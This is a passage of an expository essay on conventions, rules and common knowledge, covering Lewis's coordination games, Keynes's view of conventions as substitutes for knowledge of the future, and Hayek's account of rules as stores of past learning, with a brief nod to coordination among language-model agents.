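# Conventions and Rules as Shared Knowledge, and Coordination Among AI Agents

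## Coordination when no one knows enough

A convention is a regularity that people follow because others follow it, where a different regularity could have worked. The standard example is the side of the road on which people drive, and philosophers have long treated money and language as conventions too. David Hume gave the first systematic account of conventions in the eighteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), philosophers then largely neglected the idea until David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), rebuilt it with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. Some economists came to conventions instead by asking how people manage to act when they know too little about the future. John Maynard Keynes, Friedrich Hayek and the game theorists who took up Lewis's work gave different accounts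 of what a convention does for the people who follow it, and especially of how much knowledge it contains.

### The driving game

Two cars approach each other on a narrow road. Each driver can keep left or right, and they will collide unless both choose the same side. Neither minds which side it is. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) applies Lewis's simplest game to this case, where each player gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Each cell below gives the first driver's payoff and then the second's.

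| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no party would gain by changing its action alone. Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, since a driver who switched alone would drop from a payoff of 1 to 0, and so is both keeping right. The two mismatched cells are not equilibria, because either driver could gain by switching. A coordination problem is a situation like this one, in which each party's best action depends on what the others do and more than one combination of actions would work. The parties' interests need not coincide perfectly, because Lewis requires only that the shared ones outweigh the conflicting ones, as when two people prefer different restaurants but would much rather eat together than apart.

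Suppose the first driver believes the second will keep left with probability *p*. Keeping left then has an expected payoff of *p*, and keeping right an expected payoff of 1 − *p*, so she should keep left if *p* is above one half and right if it is below. To estimate *p*, she has to predict what he will do, which depends on what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him. Lewis follows this reasoning through its layers and finds that it can only derive expectations from other expectations, so she can work back to a choice only if she already has an expectation at some layer.

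Swapping "left" and "right" everywhere in the table leaves it unchanged. The same swap therefore turns any argument for keeping left that rests only on the payoffs and on both drivers being rational into an equally good argument for keeping right. The drivers could each toss a coin, which game theorists count as a further equilibrium because neither side of the road is better against a coin-tosser, but they would then collide half the time.

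Real drivers rarely face this difficulty because they have seen which side of the road other people use, and the table does not include that information.

### Ignorance of the world and ignorance of other people

The two drivers know everything relevant about the road, the cars and the consequences of a crash. They lack only knowledge of each other, so with radios they could settle their problem in seconds. Someone deciding whether to put money into a copper mine doesn't know what the mine will yield. Keynes wrote in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that we have little and sometimes no basis for estimating what a mine, a railway or a textile factory will yield in ten years. Even an investor who could read every other investor's mind would not know what the ore will turn out to be like, or what someone will invent that makes copper wire obsolete.

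Someone who knows a place well from maps can still struggle to learn how people there will behave. Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* gives the example of two vehicles approaching the same crossroads. In some places and times, the driver who will arrive first has had priority; in others, it has been the driver on the more important road, or the one coming from the right. Sugden observes that a newcomer to a country may find it surprisingly hard to tell which of these conventions is in force, or whether any is.

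How much this ignorance matters depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the driving game, a driver only needs to be more than 50 per cent confident about what the other driver will do. Lewis gives another game in which two players earn 3 each if both choose the first option and 1 each if both choose the second, but the first player loses 26 if she chooses the first option and her partner chooses the second. She needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that her partner will choose the first option before it is the better choice for her. At 80 per cent, she would lose 2.8 on average by choosing the first option and gain 0.2 by choosing the second, even though both players would prefer that they both choose the first.

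Many decisions involve both kinds of ignorance. Keynes gives the example of a share that costs 25. An investor believes that its long-run prospects justify a price of 30, but that the market will value it at 20 in three months. Keynes thought it would not be sensible for her to buy. Her judgment of the business may be sound, but her judgment of other investors overrides it. The boundary between the two kinds of ignorance is not sharp, since the future price of copper depends partly on what people will do. The distinction is still worth keeping, because people may learn from a convention what to expect of one another but learn nothing about the mine.

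### Risk and uncertainty

A risk is calculable when someone knows the odds but not the outcome. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, and a winning bet on a single number pays 35 times the stake. The expected result of a one-pound bet is therefore 35 × 1/37 − 1 × 36/37, a loss of about 2.7 pence. A gambler who cannot predict where the ball will land can still estimate how much she will lose over many spins, and the casino runs its business on the same calculation.

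Keynes used "uncertainty" to mean ignorance of the future that leaves no basis for a numerical probability. In *The General Theory of Employment*, an article replying to critics of his book, Keynes (1937) wrote that roulette is not uncertain in this sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. He applied the term to the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, and the position of private wealth-owners in the society of 1970. On these, he wrote, "We simply do not know." He did not mean that such events were unlikely, only that no one could calculate how likely they were.

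In *The General Theory*, Keynes rejected the idea that a person who knows nothing should treat every possibility as equally likely and calculate from there, because it leads to absurdities. Suppose an investor knows only that a kilogram of copper will cost between 1 and 3 pounds. If she treats every price in that range as equally likely, the chance of a price below 2 pounds is 50 per cent. But she could describe the same ignorance by saying that a pound will buy between a third of a kilogram and a whole one. If she treats every quantity in that range as equally likely, the chance that a pound buys more than half a kilogram is 75 per cent. A pound buys more than half a kilogram exactly when the price is below 2 pounds, so she has given the same event two different probabilities without learning anything new.

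The distinction between risk and uncertainty does not neatly match the distinction between ignorance of the world and ignorance of other people. The odds in roulette concern the world and can be calculated. The odds of what other drivers will do can often be calculated too. Someone who has passed ten thousand cars, all keeping right, has good grounds for estimating how likely the next one is to do the same. *Are conventions solutions?*, by Bessis, de Larquier and Latsis, points out that game theorists who study conventions nearly always consider this kind of case. The players in their models choose among alternatives they know perfectly and estimate the odds from what others have done before. This describes traffic fairly well, but it much less clearly describes two parties who meet for the first time in a situation neither has seen, and it leaves out Keynes's investor, who cannot even list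 the possibilities.

### Convention, rule, norm and protocol

People use these four words loosely in everyday speech, and writers on the subject do not all distinguish them in the same way. The senses below overlap, but each has a feature that the others can lack.

A **convention** depends on other people following it, and an alternative would also have worked. Lewis's example comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where for about a decade the telephone system cut off local calls without warning after three minutes. To reconnect, one person had to ring back while the other waited, because if both rang they would get an engaged tone. Residents settled on the original caller ringing back. The person called could have done it instead, or the older of the two, with only a little more trouble.

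A **rule** is a general guide to conduct, written or unwritten, that people follow without working out each case from scratch. "Stay two seconds behind the car in front" is a rule but hardly a convention, because a driver benefits from following it even if nobody else on the road does.

A **norm** is a rule backed by the belief that one ought to follow it, and often by disapproval or sanctions. Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025), in *The psychology of normative cognition*, note that a norm need not be written into law, or anywhere else, to influence behaviour. A norm can persist after most people stop following it, as in the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's example of a social circle where guests are supposed to send a thank-you note after a dinner party, though few still do. Norms can also outlast their usefulness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* observes that many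 are inefficient and even widely unpopular.

A **protocol** is an explicit, published set of rules for how machines or programs exchange messages. The Hypertext Transfer Protocol specifies how a web browser asks for a page and how a server answers, including the number 404 that the server sends when it cannot find the page. The number is as arbitrary as the side of the road people drive on, but the protocol's designers wrote it down so that programmers could follow it, whereas nobody had to publish the Oberlin practice.

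One practice can fit several of these descriptions. Keeping right in the United States is a convention, a rule that learners memorise, and a norm, since other drivers will be angry with anyone who breaks it and the police will stop him. Lewis concluded that the police do not make it any less a convention, because if he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would too, "highway patrol or no highway patrol." He also argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people see anyone who departs from one as acting against their interests and his own. Gilbert replies that a tendency is not enough. She holds that the "ought" is part of what a convention is, and that Lewis's account leaves it out.

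### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* opens with a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's gown. She glares at him, and he apologizes and says it was his fault. She already knew that, but now she learns that he knows it too, and they both know that she has learned it.

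The extra layers of knowledge about what others know can decide what people do. Suppose an island is about to switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, and the government announces the change by private letter. Ann and Ben both receive the letter. Ann sees Ben reading his, but Ben does not see her and does not know whether hers has arrived. Ben suspects that Ann has not heard, so he expects her to keep left, and he keeps left too. Ann can work this out, so she also keeps left. Both know about the switch, and Ann even knows that Ben knows, yet both drive on the old side. A broadcast that everyone watched, and saw everyone else watching, would have prevented this.

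Nobody runs through an endless series of such thoughts, and Lewis doubted that people often hold expectations beyond about the fourth layer. He still made common knowledge part of his definition of convention. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore, among others, have attacked that requirement.

### What a convention might store

Bessis and colleagues find that economists broadly agree that conventions involve coordination and regularities in behaviour, are arbitrary, and are responses to uncertainty. Economists disagree about the last of these. For Keynes, a convention is a substitute for knowledge of the future that no one can have, and contains no such knowledge itself. For Hayek, the rules a society has inherited contain knowledge that no single person who follows them has. For equilibrium theorists, who analyse conventions as equilibria of games like the driving game, a convention contains expectations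 about what other people will do.

They disagree about whether people who follow a convention use knowledge about the world or only knowledge about one another. The answer matters to anyone who wants to change a convention. If conventions consist only of mutual expectations, replacing one is always a matter of getting everybody to switch together, as Sweden did in 1967 when it moved from driving on the left to driving on the right. If some conventions also contain learning about the world, a reformer may discard something useful that nobody could have explained to her. Keynes's view implies a different risk, that a convention with no knowledge behind it can break down suddenly without anyone trying to change it.

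Language-model agents are programs that use a large language model to choose and carry out actions over several steps. The question arises for them because they must often act on partial information with people or machines they don't know. What they can safely rely on depends on the knowledge their conventions and protocols contain.

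## Keynes on conventions in place of knowledge that cannot be had

Keynes's account of conventions builds on his work on probability, which long predates his writing on stock markets. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), as Bessis and colleagues explain, he treated a probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. Evidence can prove a conclusion, rule it out, or support it to some degree in between. Keynes thought that this degree often had no numerical value, whereas many earlier writers had assumed that it always had one, even when nobody knew what it was.

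Keynes gave the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. The barometer counts against rain and the clouds count for it, and there may be no common scale on which to weigh them. In that case, rain is neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely. He concluded that the walker might as well decide on a whim and waste no time debating it.

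People still put numbers on such things when they have to. In August 1912, underwriters at Lloyd's of London would insure against Woodrow Wilson winning the US presidential election for 60 per cent of the sum insured, against William Taft winning for 30 per cent, and against Theodore Roosevelt winning for 20 per cent. Anyone who sold 100 pounds of cover against each man at these rates would collect 110 pounds and pay out 100, whichever of the three won. An underwriter could do this without any idea of the candidates' chances, so the exact prices need not have matched any exact probabilities.

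Keynes also distinguished how probable a conclusion is from how much evidence bears on it, which he called the weight of the argument. Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of black and white balls, and another contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. He put the chance of drawing a white ball at one half in both cases, but the figure for the first urn rests on more evidence. In 1921 he doubted that weight mattered much in practice, but in *The General Theory* (1936) he argued that investors act on their confidence in a forecast as well as on the forecast itself, and a footnote there refers readers to his earlier chapter on weight. An investor might forecast the same yield from two mines and still hesitate to invest in the one that nobody has surveyed.

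### Assuming that things will go on as they are

Investors on a stock exchange price hundreds of companies every day, although hardly anyone can estimate what those companies will earn in ten years. Keynes argued that they manage this by tacitly agreeing to assume that the existing state of affairs will continue indefinitely, unless they have specific reasons to expect a change. They do not believe it will, since experience has taught them that this is most unlikely. They also treat the current price of a share as the correct one given what people know, even though people know too little for any single price to be correct.

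This fits the definition of a convention. Investors could have settled on a different assumption, such as that every price will drift back to its twenty-year average. But an investor who was the only one to make that assumption would keep misjudging what others were willing to pay.

Keynes gave two reasons for thinking it sensible to follow the convention. The first, which applies even to a person acting alone, is that it would be foolish to give great weight to very uncertain matters, so it is reasonable to rely on facts one is fairly sure of, even if they are less relevant. The second depends on what everyone else does. Suppose a share trades at 100 and other investors keep to the convention. Over the next three months, its price will change only if there is news, such as a strike or a large new order. An investor can form her own view about such news, which is unlikely to be very large,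 and she can sell if she dislikes what she hears. She faces the same limited decision every three months, so she could hold the share for ten years without ever having to estimate what the company would earn ten years ahead.

The convention therefore makes the investment reasonably safe for her by replacing a question she cannot answer with one she can, but it gives her no knowledge of the company's distant future. Each shareholder can get out by selling to another, but the community as a whole cannot take its money back, because it has already built the railway or dug the mine.

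In his 1937 article, Keynes described three techniques that people use to act as if they had made a proper calculation. They assume that the present is a much better guide to the future than past experience justifies. They assume that current prices and output reflect a correct assessment of future prospects. And because they know that their own judgment is worthless, they try to copy the majority, who may be better informed.

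These techniques depend on other people to different extents. A castaway on an island could assume that next month will resemble this one, but he would have nobody to copy. Keynes reserved the phrase "conventional judgment" for what results when everyone in a society tries to copy everyone else. He granted only that the rest of the world is "perhaps better informed." Copying can spread real knowledge if some of the people being copied have studied the business, but if all of them are copying, their agreement is no evidence about the business, because nobody has studied it.

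### Why the convention is precarious

The convention protects an investor only while she can count on others to keep to it. Keynes thought the way modern stock markets had developed made this harder.

Keynes began with how business ownership had changed. In earlier times, owners mostly ran their businesses themselves or were close to those who did. They often invested because they enjoyed building something, and they could rarely get their money out again. As ownership passed to shareholders who did not manage the business and knew little about it, share prices came to reflect less real knowledge.

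The stock exchange also let these shareholders change their minds every day. Keynes compared this to a farmer who taps his barometer after breakfast, takes his money out of farming between 10 and 11 in the morning, and considers putting it back later in the week. The daily share prices, which rest on a convention, affect which factories get built, because there is no sense in building a new factory if a similar one can be bought for less. Suppose a new factory would cost 10 million pounds. A promoter will not build it if the market values a similar company at 8 million, but if the valuation is 12 million, he can build it and sell shares in it at a profit.

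Prices that depend on the opinions of many people who know little can change for poor reasons. Keynes repeated a story that shares in American ice companies sold for more in summer, when profits were high, than in winter, although every investor knew the high profits were seasonal. He also suggested that a bank holiday could add several million pounds to the market value of the British railways. Such opinions can swing violently because few of the people who hold them have strong convictions about what the business is worth. Violent swings are most likely in abnormal times, when people find it hard to believe that things will go on as they are, even if nobody can say what will change.

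Keynes argued that expert investors mostly try to predict these mistakes rather than correct them, since a professional can make money by working out what the public will think of a share a few months from now. He called this speculation, and he called forecasting what an asset will yield over its whole life enterprise. Some people do invest on long-term forecasts, and he thought it made a vast difference to a market whether they outweighed the speculators. But their work is harder and riskier. They need larger reserves to sit through temporary falls in price, and they cannot safely borrow much. If they manage other people's money, they also have to answer to committees and boards, which tend to regard independent judgment as eccentric. Keynes remarked that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." A fund manager may therefore follow the crowd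 to keep his job, even when he thinks the crowd is wrong.

Keynes half-seriously considered making the purchase of an investment permanent, like marriage, so that buyers would have to think about its long-term prospects. But he saw that many people would then hold on to their money instead of investing it. Cautious people invest because they are free to sell, but the same freedom lets them all sell at once. As a milder remedy, he suggested a substantial tax on share transactions in the United States.

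### The beauty contest as a number game

Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A reader who wants to win has to predict what the others will choose, rather than pick the faces that she or most people find prettiest, because the others are also trying to guess what everyone else will choose. Keynes called this the "third degree" of reasoning, and believed that some people practised the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

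The difficulty appears in a game in which ten people each write down a number from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. Whoever is closest to the average wins a prize, and players who tie share it. If all ten write 37, the average is 37 and they share the prize. If one of them writes 47 instead, the average rises to 38. She misses it by 9 and the others miss it by 1, so she loses her share. Everyone choosing 37 is therefore an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing any other single number in the range.

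Like the two drivers on the narrow road, the players can't settle on one of these by reasoning alone, but they can by following a convention. If they play every week, they might all repeat last week's average, much as Keynes's investors assume that present conditions will continue. This works as long as the players expect one another to do it. If a rumour convinces all of them that everyone else will write 60, each of them should write 60 too, and the rumour will turn out to be right, even though the rules and the prize haven't changed.

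Now suppose the target is two thirds of the average. The average cannot be higher than 100, so the target cannot be higher than 66.7, and there is no point in guessing above that. If everyone realises this, the average cannot be above 66.7 and the target cannot be above 44.4. Further rounds of the same reasoning lower the limit to 29.6 and then to 19.8. After *k* rounds the limit is 100 × (2/3)^*k*, which is below 2 after ten rounds and keeps shrinking towards zero. Zero is the only number that equals two thirds of itself, so it is the only number all the players can settle on, and they need no convention to find it.

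The players do need to trust one another to follow the argument to its end. Suppose nine players write 30 and the tenth writes 0. The average is 27 and the target is two-thirds of that, or 18, so the nine miss by 12 while the tenth misses by 18. She worked out the equilibrium correctly but loses because she was wrong about the other players.

The game becomes more like a share market if the target is a fixed amount plus two thirds of the average. The fixed amount stands for what the company will earn for its owners, and the rest stands for what other people will pay for the share. If everyone knows that the fixed amount is 10, the same reasoning leads to 30, because 10 plus two thirds of 30 is 30. In general, the answer is three times the fixed amount, so players who don't know that amount can't work out the answer, even if they reason perfectly about one another. Keynes thought that people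 who invest in a mine or a railway are often in this position, and so they fall back on a convention.

### What happens when a convention fails

Keynes thought that people who lose faith in their conventions turn to money. Because money earns no interest, he thought it would be insane to store wealth in it if everyone could calculate the future. In his view, the desire to hold money measures how much people distrust their own calculations and conventions about the future. This desire is itself partly conventional, but he believed it operates at a deeper level and takes over when the more precarious conventions weaken.

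When people become more eager to hold money, borrowers have to offer them more interest to part with it. Suppose an asset brings in 5 pounds a year for ever. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a buyer would pay 100 pounds for it. At 6.25 per cent, the same income is worth only 80 pounds. If the asset costs 90 pounds to build, it is worth building at the lower rate but not at the higher one. The circumstances that make people want to hold money also tend to make them expect the asset to earn less, which lowers its value further.

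In *The General Theory*, Keynes distinguished the confidence of investors from the confidence of the banks that lend to them. Losing either is enough to bring share prices down, but the market can't recover until both return.

These failures can leave people out of work for a long time. In *J. M. Keynes on History and Convention*, Davis (1997) argues that Keynes's explanation of lasting unemployment depends on his view of conventions. If workers accept lower wages to find jobs, they have less to spend, and firms that sell less may cut jobs again. Businesses could provide the extra demand needed by investing, but they may not, because their investment depends on a conventional view of the future that may be pessimistic.

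### Keynes's regret about rules

Keynes had not always taken conventions seriously. In 1938 he read a paper called "My Early Beliefs" to the Memoir Club, a circle of his friends, about the views they had held when they were young. They had learned from the philosopher G. E. Moore that people could see directly what was good, and they had claimed the right to judge every case on its merits. Davis quotes Keynes as saying that "we repudiated entirely customary morals, conventions and traditional wisdom." Keynes now thought that this had rested on a disastrously mistaken view of human nature. He said that most people were not reasonable enough to do safely without rules, and that civilization was a thin crust "only maintained by rules and conventions skilfully put across and guilefully preserved."

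Davis connects this change of mind with a criticism by Frank Ramsey, a younger Cambridge philosopher. Ramsey said that he could not perceive the logical relations that Keynes called probabilities, and suspected that nobody else could either. Keynes later wrote of Ramsey, "I think he is right." Davis agrees with the economist Jochen Runde that Keynes almost certainly still kept the idea, from his book on probability, that probabilities can be ranked without numbers. But if people cannot directly perceive what is probable, they have to form their judgments in some other way. Davis thinks Keynes came to believe that they compare their own opinions with those they attribute to other people. On this reading, a convention is a temporarily settled state of opinion that emerges from many such judgments and then influences the next ones.

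Davis has to reconstruct much of this, because Keynes never worked out a general theory of convention. Conventions also have a different purpose in the 1938 paper than in *The General Theory*, where investors use a convention because they cannot know what a mine will earn. The moral rules in the paper restrain people who might otherwise behave badly. A rule can serve either purpose without containing knowledge that its followers lack. Keynes's regret about "traditional wisdom" comes closer to the idea that rules contain such knowledge, but in the passages Davis quotes, he praises rules for holding civilization together and does not claim that they store what earlier generations learned.

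### Later readings

Post-Keynesian economists developed Keynes's idea of uncertainty much further than his idea of convention. Bessis and colleagues compare three of these economists.

George Shackle argued that nobody can know the future because it does not yet exist. People making decisions have to imagine what might happen, and their hopes and fears affect what they imagine. They also know that their plans depend on what other people are imagining. Shackle thought that businesses deceive themselves into believing their investments are based on knowledge, and that they may become unable to decide anything when events destroy this "structure of pretended knowledge."

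Paul Davidson put the point in statistical terms. Economists often assume that the processes they study are ergodic, meaning roughly that their long-run behaviour does not depend on where they start, so a long record of the past is a reliable guide to the future. A casino can assume this about a roulette wheel. But a forecast of horse-drawn cabs' earnings in the twentieth century based on their earnings in the nineteenth would have been badly wrong, however long the record. Davidson held that many important economic decisions resemble the cab forecast, because the people making them expect changes they cannot foresee.

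Tony Lawson went back to Keynes's work on probability. As Bessis and colleagues present his view, a person faces true uncertainty when she can neither put a number on a probability nor rank it against others. Someone who knows only that rain is more likely than snow is not uncertain in Lawson's sense, because she can rank the two even though she has no numbers.

French economists of the *économie des conventions* school define a convention as a set of interpretations and practices that people assume others share. A successful exchange strengthens that assumption but never proves it. Bessis and colleagues argue that conventions therefore transform uncertainty instead of removing it.

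Quality labels are one of their examples. A label puts products that were once hard to compare into a single class and directs buyers' attention to how well they meet a manufacturing standard. With this convention, a buyer's uncertainty shifts from whether she can trust a particular seller to whether the label measures what she cares about and whether other people will keep accepting it. The new uncertainty may be easier to live with.

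The French economists also point out that people can disagree about how to judge the same thing. They describe six general standards of worth, including market price, technical efficiency, reputation and the collective interest. Two people might accept every fact about a railway line and still disagree about whether to keep it open, because one judges it by its profits and the other by the villages it serves. Other people's standards are therefore a source of uncertainty that would remain even if everyone could foresee the line's earnings exactly. The French school extends Keynes's idea to cases he did not discuss, but its examples are less helpful for understanding his own problem, in which nobody can foresee the earnings at all.

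People can also stop noticing that they are relying on a convention. When it works repeatedly, they question it less and tend to dismiss small failures, until following it becomes routine. Bessis and colleagues use this to explain why conventional behaviour can feel automatic. Their explanation suggests that a convention may look most secure when people have stopped checking whether it still works.

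### The missing anchor

A critic could object that Keynes gives expectations no stable basis. If investors' forecasts rest on a convention that can change without warning, the theory can explain any price movement after it happens, by saying that the convention held when prices stayed steady and broke when they crashed.

Keynes wrote that long-term expectations are often steady and do not depend entirely on waves of irrational psychology, and he described several things that limit how much the distant future matters. One is compound interest. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the first ten years provide about 61 per cent of the present value of an income that lasts for ever, and the first twenty provide about 85 per cent. An investor who knows almost nothing about the third decade can therefore still have a fair idea of what the asset is worth. Long leases pass some of the risk of a building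 from its owner to its tenants. Public utilities often have a monopoly and the right to charge enough to secure a set return. Public authorities may invest for social reasons without waiting for proof of a profit.

The post-Keynesian reply adds that a convention can itself be an anchor. Davis writes that rules and conventions anchored individual behaviour in Keynes's later thinking, since people form their judgments partly from the settled opinions of others. Such an anchor need not rest on knowledge of the future, just as drivers keep reliably to one side of the road without believing that it is the better side. Bessis and colleagues are more cautious about markets, arguing that if the techniques Keynes described in 1937 did stabilise a market, this would be luck that no investor could rationally have expected.

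The reply answers part of the objection. Keynes's account has a testable implication, which is that changes of mood should affect the value of a building with a thirty-year lease less than the value of a company whose profits lie far in the future. But neither Keynes nor Davis explains how to tell in advance when a convention is about to fail. Davis acknowledges that defining a convention as a settled state of opinion does little to show how precarious it is. A post-Keynesian could answer, consistently with Keynes's view of uncertainty, that nobody should expect to predict when incalculable events will happen. But an investor who relies on the convention would still have no way of knowing how long she can go on doing so.

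## Hayek on rules as stores of past learning

Keynes's investors follow a convention because nobody knows what a mine will earn in thirty years. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist who took a chair at the London School of Economics in 1931, started from a different kind of ignorance. In an economy, somebody usually knows facts such as that a tin mine has flooded or that a ship is about to sail half empty, but most of the people whose plans depend on them don't. Hayek first asked how people can use what others know now. He later extended his answer to what earlier generations had learned, including things nobody alive could put into words.

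### How plans come to fit together

*Economics and knowledge* (Hayek, 1937) uses house-building to explain what economists should mean by equilibrium. Suppose brickmakers are making enough bricks for 100 houses, plumbers are preparing pipes for 100, and families are saving to buy 100. All of them can carry out their plans. If the families are saving for only 70, somebody is bound to be disappointed. Hayek called a set of plans an equilibrium when each person relies on the others doing exactly what they intend to do. His meaning is close to the game theorists', but it covers plans that stretch over months or years.

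People's plans can fit together perfectly and still fail because people are wrong about the world. A fire may destroy the bricks, or an invention may mean that houses need fewer pipes. Hayek judged change by what people had expected. He would have called it a change if the seasons stopped alternating and the weather stayed the same, because everyone had planned for the seasons.

Economists usually explained how people's plans match by assuming a perfect market, in which everyone learns of every event at once. Hayek objected that this assumes what they need to explain, since people who know everything relevant to their decisions are in equilibrium by definition. He asked how little people could know and still have plans that match. His partial answer was that they have to be right only about the things they will test by carrying out their plans. A brickmaker has to be right about how many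 bricks builders will buy, because he will soon find out. He doesn't need to know about better clay under the next field if nothing in his plan leads him to dig there.

An equilibrium can thus last because people never get the chance to learn something that would make them change their plans. Hayek accepted that such an equilibrium need not be the best arrangement available. He called the general problem the division of knowledge, and thought economists had neglected it while studying the division of labour at length. In his view, they needed to explain how fragments of knowledge in many minds could produce results that a director could plan only by knowing more than any one person can.

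### Prices, and rules that people use without understanding

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against economists who wanted a central board to plan production. He granted that a board of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but said it would lack what he called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. His examples were an estate agent who knows about temporary opportunities and a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, cargo ships that follow no fixed route. People cannot send such knowledge to a central office as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality.

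Hayek then imagined that tin had become scarcer, either because someone had found a new use for it or because a source of supply had disappeared. A food company might pay 20 pounds for a thousand tin cans when it could buy glass jars for 23. If the rising price of tin pushes the cans up to 25 pounds, the company will switch to glass, which frees tin for someone who needs it more. The manager only has to compare two prices. Glass makers and their suppliers will adjust in turn, and hardly any of them will know why tin became scarcer. Hayek compared these people to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

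The comparison works less well for Keynes's share prices. The price of tin can rise because a mine owner knows that the mine has flooded. Nobody knows what a new railway will earn in its thirtieth year, so its share price cannot convey that knowledge.

Near the end of the article, Hayek wrote that people had stumbled upon the price system without understanding it. He described it as one of many such formations, along with language and most of what people inherit from their culture. He wrote that we constantly use "formulas, symbols, and rules whose meaning we do not understand," and so benefit from knowledge we do not have ourselves.

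A rule can reflect much older conditions than a price does. The price of tin reflects conditions this week, while a rule about storing grain may reflect harvests that failed two centuries ago. Vaughn (1999) finds in *Hayek's Implicit Economics* that Hayek's early work concentrated on how people communicate at a single moment. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek added the question of how they pass knowledge down through time.

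### From tools to rules of conduct

In his 1960 book, Hayek compared the way rules store past learning to the improvement of tools. A carpenter uses a plane without knowing why it has its shape, or what other shapes earlier carpenters tried. Hayek thought people use traditions and institutions in the same way. He counted habits, skills and institutions as knowledge in a broad sense because they incorporate past experience, though he admitted that some survive long after they have become a hindrance. When conditions change, people adjust their habits to deal with their own difficulties. In Vaughn's account of the book, they may together solve a problem for society that none of them had noticed.

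In "Notes on the Evolution of Systems of Rules of Conduct" (1967), Hayek distinguished the rules that individuals follow from the overall order that results when they all follow them. For example, if every driver stays two seconds behind the car in front, traffic flows smoothly, although nobody is following a rule about the flow of traffic. On ice, the same rule may produce a pile-up. Hayek argued that selection acts on the overall order. A group does well or badly because of what all its rules produce together in its particular surroundings, so a single rule is hard to judge in isolation.

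Hayek (1982) gave the argument its fullest form in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, a trilogy whose first volume came out in 1973. He wrote that people originally followed most rules of conduct without being able to state them and without aiming at the benefits that had made the rules spread. Following a rule without being able to state it is an example of tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot fully state. A young child, for example, can produce a correct sentence she has never heard before, though she could not explain the grammar.

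Hayek thought that early humans did not distinguish between what works and what is allowed. They had one established way of doing things, and they understood the world through rules about what they must or must not do in given circumstances. For example, someone who learned never to camp in a dry riverbed would have learned something about floods, but as a prohibition.

Hayek directed the argument at what he called constructivist rationalism, the belief that useful institutions must be deliberately designed, or at least that reason could fully justify them. The ancient Greeks had divided things into the natural and the artificial, which left no clear place for a language or a market price. Hayek took a third category from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, who had described things that are "the result of human action but not of human design." Hayek claimed only that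 even advanced societies owe part of their order to rules of this kind, not that every rule is one.

### How a group can learn what its members don't know

Imagine several villages in a valley where a late frost kills young plants in nine springs out of ten. Some villages sow in March and others at the end of April, for no particular reason. Nobody keeps records of the weather. The villages that sow late lose fewer crops, and their neighbours notice the fuller barns and start to sow late too. Or the neighbours may change nothing, while the late-sowing villages raise more children, who take over land the others have abandoned. Three generations later, everyone in the valley sows after a certain saint's day. If a visitor asks why, they may say that the saint protects the seed.

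The villagers are wrong about the saint, but the rule still protects them from the frost. Hayek described this process when he wrote that practices prevail because they made a group successful, not because anyone knew they would. The practice spreads through imitation in the first case and through the growth of the group in the second. In both cases, the people who follow the rule benefit from earlier trial and error that they took no part in and don't remember.

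Vaughn distinguishes two ways Hayek thought rules help people: they make others more predictable, and they preserve knowledge that the people following them may not fully understand. She finds the first idea as early as *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he compared formal laws to an instrument of production because they help people predict what those they work with will do. The sowing date helps in both ways. The man who hires out his oxen and the labourers who walk over from the next valley can plan around it, and for that purpose it is a convention, since any date would do if everyone kept to it. The date also preserves knowledge, because only a late date avoids the frost, and even a farmer who lived alone would gain by keeping to it.

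A reformer who noticed only the first service might move the sowing to March to suit the labourers. If she persuaded everyone to change on the same day, their plans would still fit together, but the frost would kill the crop.

Hayek denied that he had borrowed this theory from biology. He thought Charles Darwin had learned the idea of evolution largely from eighteenth-century writers on language, law, morals and money. He also rejected Social Darwinism because, in his view, it wrongly focused on the selection of individuals and their inborn abilities instead of the selection of practices. He denied that the theory reveals fixed stages through which societies must pass, since the outcome depends on too many particular facts for anyone to predict.

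Vaughn thinks the theory is most convincing when applied to markets, although Hayek never rewrote his economics to include it. A trader who buys in one town and sells in another has to know how people in each place bargain, pay, deliver and settle complaints. Vaughn suggests that even a technology can count as a tradition, because it consists of rules about how to make something. Such practices usually change slowly, so people can take most things for granted and adjust to the few that have changed.

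This gives Vaughn an answer to Shackle's followers. She accepts that the future is unknowable, but argues that stable institutions make some futures far more likely than others. Someone who opens a bakery cannot know what bread will sell for in ten years, but can be fairly sure that people will still pay with money and that the bakery's lease will still be binding. Vaughn concedes that a large and sudden change could make much of this knowledge useless at once, and that Hayek paid little attention to this problem after his early work on business cycles. Keynes thought his investors' convention was weakest at such times.

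### When to keep a rule one doesn't understand

Hayek argued in 1960 that people who cannot foresee the consequences of each act should keep to rules that have served well on the whole. The economist Ronald Heiner, in "The Origin of Predictable Behavior" (1983), worked out a condition under which this is true. He considered someone who normally follows a rule but could depart from it when she judges that a case is an exception, though her judgment is unreliable.

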